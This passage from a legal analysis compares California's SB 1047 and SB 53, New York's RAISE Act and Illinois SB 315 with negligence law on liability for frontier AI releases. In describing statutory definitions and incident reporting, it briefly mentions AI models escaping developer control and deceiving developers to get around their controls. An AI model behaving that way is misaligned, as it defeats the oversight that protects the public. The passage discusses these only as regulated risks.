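The change matters a lot when a developer has not ruled out a risk. A company whose tests for biological risks were inconclusive would struggle to assure anyone that its model was safe, but it might still be able to show that it had tested properly and chosen sensible safeguards.

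The final version of SB 1047 required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards.

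Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so matching industry practice would have counted in a developer's favor but would not have proved reasonable care. Negligence law treats industry custom the same way under *The T.J. Hooper*.

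### When California's Attorney General could have acted

SB 1047 would have let the state Attorney General sue developers. A court could have imposed a civil penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, or property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

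The August amendments added the requirement of harm or imminent danger. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that in July Anthropic had asked legislators to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes rather than on enforcement before any harm. But the amendments restricted only the penalties, so the Attorney General could still have sought an injunction before anyone was hurt, although Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

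He could also have claimed damages, punitive damages and legal costs. The bill did not specify whose losses the damages would cover.

### The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025

New York's bill was shorter and in some ways stricter. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, shows that the bill used the same starting thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million. The bill also covered smaller models that a company had trained on a frontier model's output at a cost of more than $5 million.

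Before deploying a model, a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate provision banned deployment if it would create such a risk. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

The original RAISE Act defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm also had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This limit on causes left a large gap. If a human attacker used a model to plan the shutdown of a payment network, the attack would have fallen outside the New York definition however much damage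 it did. California's definition would have covered it if the model gave precise instructions, the network counted as critical infrastructure and the damage reached $500 million.

Under the original RAISE Act, harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the actor's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

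If "probable" in the RAISE Act meant "more likely than not", the ban would almost never have covered biological misuse, since nobody thinks a typical release will probably lead to a pathogen attack. But lawyers have long used "probable consequence" more loosely, for something a reasonable person would anticipate. New York negligence law does not require the intervening act to be likely. The state's highest court held in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980) that a normal or foreseeable intervening act does not relieve the original wrongdoer of liability. A court would probably have read the RAISE Act the same way, but the literal wording would have favored the developer.

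Under the original RAISE Act, the Attorney General could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike under SB 1047, the penalties did not depend on harm or imminent danger. The act gave victims no right to sue under it and let developers argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

### What "unreasonable risk" meant

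Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act defined "unreasonable risk," the phrase on which both bans depended, but courts have interpreted it in other statutes. In *Forester v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1977), a federal appeals court read the phrase in a product safety law as a balancing test like the one in tort law. Regulators had to weigh the likelihood and severity of injuries against the harm that a rule would do to manufacturers and consumers. In 2016, Congress chose a different test for toxic chemicals and told regulators to decide whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable without considering costs. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act contained no such instruction, so a court would probably have considered a model's benefits as well as its dangers.

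It is less clear whether the court would have judged the release as a whole or the developer's failure to take a particular precaution. In the earlier illustration, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack gives an expected harm of $10 million. A frontier model may be worth far more than that to its users, so the release as a whole could seem reasonable. But if a $2 million outside review would have halved the chance of an attack, it would have reduced the expected harm by $5 million, and a developer that skipped it would have acted carelessly.

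If the ban compared the model's total risk with its total benefit, it would have stopped few releases, and the duty to install safeguards would have mattered more. The Attorney General would have preferred to read it as treating a risk as unreasonable if a cheap precaution would have removed much of it. That reading is closer to how negligence law uses "unreasonable risk", and it would have made the ban much stricter.

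The bans were also unclear about what the developer had to know. Both applied if an unreasonable risk existed, and neither mentioned knowledge or care. Read literally, they would have prohibited releasing a model whose dangerous ability no available test could have revealed. Dr Graham, the anaesthetist, was not negligent because he could not have known about the invisible cracks, but the bans would have applied to a developer in his position. A court could have avoided this by assessing the risk on the evidence available at release. California's move to "reasonable care" supports that approach, although the amendment did not put those words in the ban itself.

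On either reading, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. An inconclusive test alone would not have proved this, but it would have been good evidence if the possible harm was enormous and the developer had no convincing reason to skip further precautions.

### How New York removed the ban

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December. She wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She signed it on the condition that legislators amend it, a common arrangement in New York.

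Hochul had opened the negotiations by proposing a near copy of SB 53, California's disclosure statute. Legislators won back some stricter provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the ban on releasing unsafe models, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), also removed the duty to implement safeguards when it repealed and replaced the whole original article. Large developers must now write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they reduce catastrophic risks, and they face penalties if they break it, but they no longer have a separate duty to install safeguards good enough to prevent an unreasonable risk. The bill's findings state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care"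 in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but this passage explains the law's purpose and imposes no duty. The bill also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, postponing the effective date to 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the ban was therefore in force for eight days. This could matter only for a model deployed in that period, and a court might well decide that the legislature never meant the original version to operate.

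### The statutes and negligence law compared

| | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | Common-law negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | Injured people and families of the dead |
| Must harm come first? | For penalties, harm or imminent danger; not for an injunction | No | Yes, for damages |
| Who judges the risk | The developer before release; a court if the Attorney General sues | The developer before release; a court if the Attorney General sues | The developer before release; usually a jury after the injury |
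| Remedy | Penalty of up to 10 or 30 per cent of training compute cost, injunction, damages, punitive damages | Penalty of up to $10 million or $30 million, injunction | Compensation, and sometimes punitive damages |

The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to determine what counted as an unreasonable risk. This overstates the legal power, because a court would have made the final decision. The practical power might still have been considerable, since a developer threatened with a suit days before a launch may choose to accept the Attorney General's view rather than fight it.

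### Did SB 1047 restate tort law or create new liability?

Some of the bill's defenders argued that its standard was not new. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called reasonable care "the default standard in common law" and added that developers did not have to prevent all harm. Calvin wrote that the bill did not aim to override ordinary tort law, and that the original developer would not have caused or materially enabled a harm if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, by contrast, described the bill as imposing "a form of liability" on developers.

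SB 1047's defenders were mostly right that its duty of care already existed in California law. Since 1872, Section 1714 of the state's Civil Code has made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A jury could already consider every factor listed in SB 1047, and the bill expressly preserved other legal duties and remedies.

Their argument fails for much of the rest of the bill. A developer that skipped its annual independent audit would have broken the law even if its model never harmed anyone, whereas negligence liability requires harm. The Attorney General could also have collected a penalty for an imminent danger, which a negligence plaintiff cannot do. The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability to users and let courts look past corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid paying. Read literally, the release ban would also have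 applied to some careful developers.

SB 1047 would have created less new liability to victims than its opponents' language suggested. It gave victims no express right to sue, and California courts allow private suits under a statute only if the legislature intended them. Injured people would still have brought an ordinary negligence claim. The statute would have helped them, because a judge could hardly rule that developers had no duty to guard against misuse after the legislature had imposed one. A breach of the statute might also have helped to prove carelessness.

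The bill might have had a larger effect on liability for purely financial losses. Shops that lose only income in a cyberattack usually cannot sue in negligence. A court that let the Attorney General recover those losses would have created a substantial new liability, but the bill's bare reference to "monetary damages" is a weak basis for doing so.

### The hypothetical under each text

If SB 1047 had been in force when the developer released the model whose catastrophic risks it had not ruled out, the developer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement within 30 days, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to include the result of the developer's assessment of critical harms and the risk that its safety protocol would not be enough. The Attorney General would therefore have learned about the inconclusive tests about eleven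 months before the attack.

He would still have had a hard decision. To get an injunction, he would have needed to show that the developer broke the law and that irreparable injury was threatened. Mass death is irreparable, but the developer would have said that no test had found the dangerous ability. A penalty at that stage would have been harder to obtain, because it is difficult to call a danger imminent when it may not exist. His best argument would probably have been that the developer knew about stronger safeguards and chose not to install them.

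After the attack, he could have sought a penalty if the violation had caused the deaths, but he would have faced the same difficulty proving causation as victims in a negligence suit. The developer would also have argued that an ordinary person could have got the same help elsewhere. The exception for help available elsewhere probably would not have covered detailed advice on the attacker's own mistake in a failed laboratory procedure.

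Under the original RAISE Act, New York's Attorney General could have sought a penalty as soon as the developer released the model, without showing injury or imminent danger. But she might have needed an investigation or a whistleblower to learn that there was a problem. The act let her demand the full safety protocol and required the developer to keep its test results, but it did not require a signed statement about which risks the tests had failed to rule out.

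She would then have had to address the rule on intervening human actors, since a person would have carried out any pathogen attack. The developer's own filters would have been good evidence that it foresaw misuse, and the stronger safeguards it rejected would have helped show that it could have reduced the risk. The developer would have fought hardest over "probable consequence". Even if it lost, the fine for a first violation would have been at most $10 million, while the precautions in the earlier illustration cost $200 million. An injunction would have mattered much more to such a company than the fine.

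The families of the dead would have received nothing from either state's penalty. They would still have needed to sue in negligence.

### Whether lawmakers rejected the standard

A developer sued today could argue that holding it liable for deciding to release a model would impose a standard that the political branches have already rejected. California's governor vetoed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, New York's legislature repealed one, and both states chose disclosure instead.

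The veto gives this argument little support. California's legislature had approved the standard by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to two releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not object to reasonable care. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading, but he also wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. These views are consistent with requiring careless developers to compensate the people they injure.

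California courts also treat failed bills as poor evidence of what a legislature intended, as the state's supreme court explained in *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987). Bills fail for many reasons, and a failed bill does not amend existing law. Section 1714 of the Civil Code remained in force after the governor vetoed SB 1047.

The developer has a stronger argument in New York, where the legislature itself voted to remove the ban. Even so, the New York State Senate bill that removed it preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", which include negligence claims. Hochul's stated objection was that the original lacked specificity. That is a good reason not to have officials enforce a vague rule with fines, but negligence law has always applied a general standard to the facts of each case.

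The veto and the repeal could still influence a judge deciding whether a developer owes a duty of care. California judges consider the burden on the community, and a judge might conclude that officials who declined to regulate releases did not want courts to regulate them either. That conclusion would be the judge's own view of policy, since neither the veto nor the repeal requires it. The argument should carry less weight with a jury, which decides whether the developer acted reasonably on the evidence it had.

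The victims could not use SB 1047 as a legal standard, because it never became law, but they could use the public debate over it as evidence that the harm was foreseeable. By August 2024, the California bill had described mass casualties from a biological weapon that an AI model had materially enabled, and developers had lobbied over its wording. A company that took part in that debate would struggle to argue two years later that it had never considered the danger.

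## What the disclosure statutes leave to negligence law

After the veto in California and the repeal in New York, both states settled for disclosure statutes, and Illinois has since passed one too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and most of it also applies from January 2027, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. A developer can obey all three statutes and still release a model whose catastrophic risks it has not ruled out. People harmed by the model would then have to rely on negligence law for compensation.

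### Which developers and which harms

New York and Illinois copied most of their definitions from California. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computational operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

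Most of the duties fall on large developers, but smaller ones must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that ignored its duties would face no fine under those clauses.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do one of the following:

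- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The hypothetical pathogen attack fits this definition if the model gave expert-level help. A human-directed attack on a payment network falls outside it because the definition covers cyberattacks only when no human meaningfully supervises the model. Such an attack also fell outside the original RAISE Act.

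The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot avoid these laws by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

### What developers must do

The statutes require a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten matters. These include the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, how it reviews them when deciding whether to release a model, and its use of outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

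A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, though a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

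| | California SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
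| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Suits by victims | No express clause | Act creates no right to sue | Act creates no right to sue |
| Other legal duties and remedies | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |

All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each state's Attorney General sues for the penalties in the table. The New York office can also make rules requiring developers to report or publish more, a power that California's agency lacks, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

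SB 53 has no clause allowing or barring suits by victims, but a California court would probably not let them sue under the statute. The act expressly mentions suits by employees punished for reporting a danger, which suggests that the legislature would have mentioned victims too if it had wanted them to sue. Someone who lost money because of a violation might sue under California's unfair competition law, but private plaintiffs can obtain only injunctions and restitution under that law, not damages.

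### A lawful release and a small penalty

None of these laws sets an acceptable level of risk. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a July 2025 draft, explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The final version does not prescribe any either.

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical has a framework under which it will install filters and then release a model whenever tests for biological risk are inconclusive. It runs the tests, installs the filters, and releases the model on the same day it publishes a report saying it could not rule out that the model would substantially help a novice. The developer has complied with SB 53. If, a year later, a user kills thousands of people with the model's help, the developer may have to report the attack, but it owes no penalty for the release,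 and the victims get nothing under the statute.

If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the July draft would have required the developer to publish its reasons for going ahead and any limitations in the assessments it relied on. The enacted law omits this requirement, so a developer can summarise an inconclusive result without explaining why it released the model anyway. To address opponents' concerns, legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later noted.

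A developer might weaken its framework shortly before a release, since it has 30 days to publish the change. California's Attorney General could argue that the developer had to follow the version on its website until it published a new one, but the statute's text is unclear on this.

Even a developer that broke the law would face a small penalty compared with the harm. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.1 per cent of the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. If an attack killed 10,000 people, that maximum would be $100 per death, and the families would receive none of it. If an Attorney General proved ten violations, the developer would owe at most $10 million in California, or $28 million in New York or Illinois if the higher maximum for later violations applied to every one after the first. Both totals are far below the $200 million that the extra testing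 and safeguards cost in the earlier illustration.

### Frameworks and reports as evidence

Victims could still use the documents these laws require to support a negligence claim. When Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2025 that they had not ruled out biological dangers, no American statute required them to disclose this. A large developer in California must now summarise the results of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. This gives victims a dated record of what the developer knew at release, which is the time that matters most for foreseeability.

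The frameworks could also show which precautions were feasible. If four developers commission an outside review whenever their own biological tests are inconclusive, a fifth will find it hard to argue that such a review is impractical. Each developer must also describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so it would struggle to deny knowing about them. The shortage of independent experts that Ramakrishnan describes would matter somewhat less, because victims could use the published frameworks to prove some industry practices. Victims would still need an expert to explain what an outside review would have found.

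The California and Illinois statutes also help create evidence inside the company. Both require large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally, and officers and directors must normally see the reports at least once a quarter. This could matter for punitive damages, which California generally allows against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. A director who read a tester's warning and then approved the release would be an important witness. New York's amendments to the RAISE Act removed its whistleblower protections.

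False statements in a developer's transparency report would help victims mainly as evidence of what the developer knew. People killed in a pathogen attack would probably never have read the report, so their families would struggle to sue for misrepresentation, which usually requires that someone relied on the false statement. But if the developer had called inconclusive tests reassuring, a jury might infer that it knew that reporting them accurately would look bad.

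### Breaking a promise in the framework

Suppose instead that the developer promised in its framework to get an outside review whenever its biological tests were inconclusive, then skipped the review to meet a launch date. The victims would cite the promise as evidence of what reasonable care required.

Courts often hear cases in which an organisation has broken its own safety rules. *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) concerned a collision with a police car answering an emergency call. The California Supreme Court held that the police department's own driving rules were admissible, reasoning that an employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgment that a precaution is feasible. The rule does not bind the jury, which may decide that reasonable care required more or less.

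New York courts are more cautious. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man walking to his seat in the dark fell on a woman in the audience. She sued, relying partly on the opera house's rules for its ushers. The state's highest court rejected her claim, holding that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Otherwise, companies might set themselves lower standards to avoid liability.

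The developer would cite *Gilson* to argue that a voluntary promise does not fix the legal standard. But under all three statutes, a large developer that publishes a framework must follow it. The victims could therefore also argue negligence per se, the rule that breaking certain safety statutes without excuse counts as a breach of reasonable care.

The effect of this argument varies by state. California courts presume that a defendant who violated a statute was careless if the violation caused the injury, the legislature designed the statute to prevent that kind of harm, and the victim belonged to the group the legislature meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption. New York courts treat breach of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself. In Illinois, breach of a safety statute is prima facie evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut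 by showing that it acted reasonably.

The developer would have serious objections in all three states. It could argue that the legislature meant the law to inform the public, not to prevent pathogen attacks. It could add that courts borrow safety rules from statutes because a legislature has judged what is safe, whereas here the developer wrote the rule itself. In New York and Illinois, it would also argue that negligence per se would let victims bring the private suits that the legislature declined to create. American courts disagree about whether a clause disclaiming a private right to sue also bars negligence per se. A judge might reasonably let the jury consider the broken promise as evidence of negligence but not as conclusive proof.

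The violation must also have caused the harm. A developer that publishes its framework two weeks late breaks the law without helping any attacker. Victims who sue over a skipped review must prove the same causal chain as those who sue over skipped testing.

### Incident reports and audits

Few events count as critical safety incidents. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model only if someone is hurt or killed, unless the event also falls into another category. It generally need not report near misses, such as when a user gets past the filters but then fails in the laboratory. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Victims of a first attack would therefore rarely have an earlier report to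 rely on, but victims of a second attack with the same model might, and they could argue that the developer should have withdrawn the model after the first.

Reporting a misuse attack could also weaken the developer's defense against a negligence claim. The only reporting category that clearly fits is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which by definition is foreseeable and involves a material contribution from the model. A developer that reported the attack in this category would come close to conceding both foreseeability and causation, though its lawyers would probably add that the company admitted neither. If the developer didn't report the attack, it would risk a fine of $1 million or $3 million, which might concern it less than the damages it could owe in a negligence suit.

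SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 all exempt incident reports from public records requests, so victims could not use those requests to get copies from the state. The reports might still be used in court. California's public records law leaves litigants' rights to obtain evidence intact, and victims who had sued could ask the developer for its own copy. A federal statute gives railway companies' official accident reports stronger protection by barring their use in damages suits over the events they describe. None of the three AI laws contains such a bar.

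The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will add evidence from outside the company by requiring a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and the developer's reasons for it. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

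If an audit identified a problem before release, victims could use the audit to show that the developer knew about it. But the auditor assesses compliance with the statute, including whether the developer followed its framework, and does not have to decide whether the framework was good enough. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass its audit and show the jury the clean report.

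### Redactions and vague promises

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Details of which laboratory steps a model helped with would be valuable to a plaintiff but could also help an attacker. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years.

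Redactions would hurt victims most at the start of a suit. Federal judges dismiss complaints that do not allege enough facts to make a claim plausible, and victims usually have to file theirs before they can demand internal documents. If the suit survives, the judge can order the developer to hand over the unredacted text on condition that the victims' lawyers keep it confidential.

Vague promises are a more lasting problem, because a judge can order a company to disclose its framework but cannot make its promises more precise. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the ten matters. The New York State Senate's text is somewhat stricter, requiring a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. Under either law, a developer might promise only "appropriate" safeguards, and victims would struggle to show that it had broken that promise.

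Using frameworks as evidence may encourage developers to draft them vaguely. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The statutes only partly counteract this, because they require a large developer to summarise the assessments it carries out under its framework but let it choose most of the details of those assessments. Vague drafting is a limited defence, since victims can still argue that a reasonable developer would have done more, whatever the framework promised.

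### The finding on "due care"

The last of SB 53's opening findings says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", a statement New York later copied.

In California, as in New York, the finding imposes no duty, so a victim could not sue a developer for violating it. It appears in the act's introductory section, outside the provisions that the act adds to California's codes, and the penalty clause does not mention it. A California appeal court explained in *Yeager v. Blue Cross of California* (2009) that such findings can help courts interpret an ambiguous statute but are not binding.

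The act's comment on the importance of care could still influence a California judge deciding whether policy justifies exempting developers from the ordinary duty of care, because it shows that the legislature did not think disclosure was enough to keep people safe. It also weakens the argument that the veto of SB 1047 rejected any requirement of care. The developer would reply that legislators knew how to require care, because they had tried to do so a year earlier, and that this time they only commented on its importance. But the act also preserves all other legal duties and remedies, which undercuts that reply. Together, the two passages suggest that the legislature expected negligence law to continue to apply.

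Another finding lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible dangers of advanced AI systems developed without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". Victims could cite it as a public warning that any developer releasing a model after September 2025 should have known about. Like the 2024 debate over SB 1047, it concerns AI in general, so it would not show that a particular model was dangerous.

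The findings would help victims less in proving a breach, because a jury could not tell from the phrase "due care" whether four more weeks of testing were necessary. A judge might also keep the findings from jurors, in case they concluded that the legislature had already decided the developer was careless. The Illinois act has no such findings, so victims there would rely on its clause preserving other legal duties. The equivalent clauses in California and New York also give victims a stronger argument than the findings do.

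## Whether compliance with a statute or code of practice is a defence

American courts have held for more than a century that a company can obey the law and still be negligent, although they let the jury take compliance into account. If the victims sue, the developer in the hypothetical could therefore be found negligent even if it did everything the disclosure statutes require, including publishing its framework on time, following it, and reporting honestly that its biological tests were inconclusive.

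The modern rule, in section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, is that compliance with a relevant statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find the defendant negligent for leaving out precautions that the statute did not require. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), a train had killed a man at a street crossing. No official had ordered the railway to station a flagman there, but the US Supreme Court held that the jury could decide that reasonable care required one. English courts take the same approach. In *Bux v Slough Metals* (1973), a foundry had obeyed safety regulations by giving a worker goggles, but the Court of Appeal held it negligent for not pressing him to wear them.

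Under the one exception in section 16, a defendant is not negligent for omitting a precaution that would have forced it to break a statute. This won't help the developer, because no disclosure statute forbids a company from testing for longer or installing better filters.

### Why a breach proves more than compliance

A court can treat running a red light as careless in itself because the legislature specifically prohibited it. This doctrine, negligence per se, has no counterpart that protects defendants who comply, since a driver who stops at the light may still be careless in many other ways.

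Section 14 of the Restatement uses much the same test as California courts. The legislature must have designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Breach of a reporting duty rarely meets this test. If a developer reports an incident after 20 days instead of 15, it has broken a rule about informing the state, not one about how to build or release a model. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), where a chiropractor without a medical licence treated a patient who became paralysed. The court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, because her injury depended on how skilfully he had treated her. New York's legislature later changed the rule for unlicensed medical practice, but the reasoning still applies to breaches of other paperwork requirements.

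One exception is *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), in which a doctor treated a baby with suspicious injuries and sent her home, where her mother's partner beat her again. The California Supreme Court let her sue partly on the ground that the doctor had broken a law requiring him to report suspected abuse. The legislature had required such reports so that the authorities could prevent further abuse.

Victims of a second attack with the same AI model could make a similar argument if the developer had concealed the first. Their case would be weaker than the child's because a report of abuse identifies a child whom officials can remove from danger, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to withdraw a model. The victims would have to show what someone would have done in response to the report and that this would have stopped the second attacker.

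### When compliance carries weight

Compliance is most persuasive when a legislature or regulator has considered the danger and the precaution that the plaintiff raises. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin whose label warned in English about a rare and dangerous illness. The baby became severely disabled. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer was not liable for failing to print the warning in Spanish. State and federal authorities had considered the language of drug labels and required only English, and the court thought they were better placed to decide which other languages to require.

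The developer has no comparable decision to rely on, because SB 53 let it choose its own safeguards. Compliance proves only that the developer told the public what it planned to do and then did it. A plaintiff can accept this and still argue that the plan was inadequate.

Compliance could still help the developer in smaller ways. It rebuts any suggestion that the company hid the danger, which matters for punitive damages. It also shows that staff followed a process instead of improvising to meet a launch date. This is valuable evidence if the process was good, which the developer has to prove separately.

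### Voluntary standards in an American court

The same analysis applies to standards that no law requires. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo said that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while AI safety norms are still emerging. A published standard can supply some of those norms.

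The most likely candidate for a relevant code of practice is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Judges generally let juries hear about a respected voluntary standard, usually through an expert witness, but the standard does not bind juries any more than a company's own safety rules do. Kierans and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the effect of such frameworks when they argue that negligence law already gives them legal force. Their reason is that courts ask what was reasonable and not merely what was common.

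The NIST framework is also too general to decide the hypothetical case. It organises risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and expressly leaves each organisation to choose how much risk to tolerate. A developer could follow every part of it and still release a model that most people would think too dangerous. NIST does not certify compliance, so a developer's claim to have complied is only its own assessment.

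The framework may help the victims more than the developer. It advises that if catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. The victims would present this as a government agency's view of what a careful company does. The developer would reply that a risk that hasn't been ruled out isn't necessarily present, and that its filters managed whatever risk there was. The framework doesn't resolve this disagreement, which the jury would face even without it.

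Some states have gone further than common law. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some proposals offer safe harbours, which protect companies from some liability if they follow practices such as the NIST framework. Texas's 2025 AI statute already includes a defence of this type, but only the state's Attorney General can sue under that statute, so the defence does not bar a victim's ordinary negligence claim.

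### What signing the EU code does

The European Union has a more formal code. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined.

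Signing the code is voluntary. Until there is an official European technical standard, a provider that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act. A provider that does not sign must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act.

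The code is more demanding than SB 53 about when a model may be released. A signatory must set criteria in advance for which systemic risks it will accept, and may release a model only after determining that its risks meet them. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. This comes close to a conduct standard, although the company still writes the criteria.

None of this protects a signatory from a claim for damages. The AI Act does not give injured people a right to sue or replace national tort law. In Germany, for example, a person can claim damages from someone who broke a statute that protects individuals, but courts have yet to decide which provisions of the AI Act qualify. A signatory could cite its compliance with the code as evidence of care, and a claimant could cite a departure from it as evidence of carelessness. American claimants could also cite a departure, because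 a developer that followed a safety procedure for European regulators would struggle to argue that it was impractical elsewhere.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

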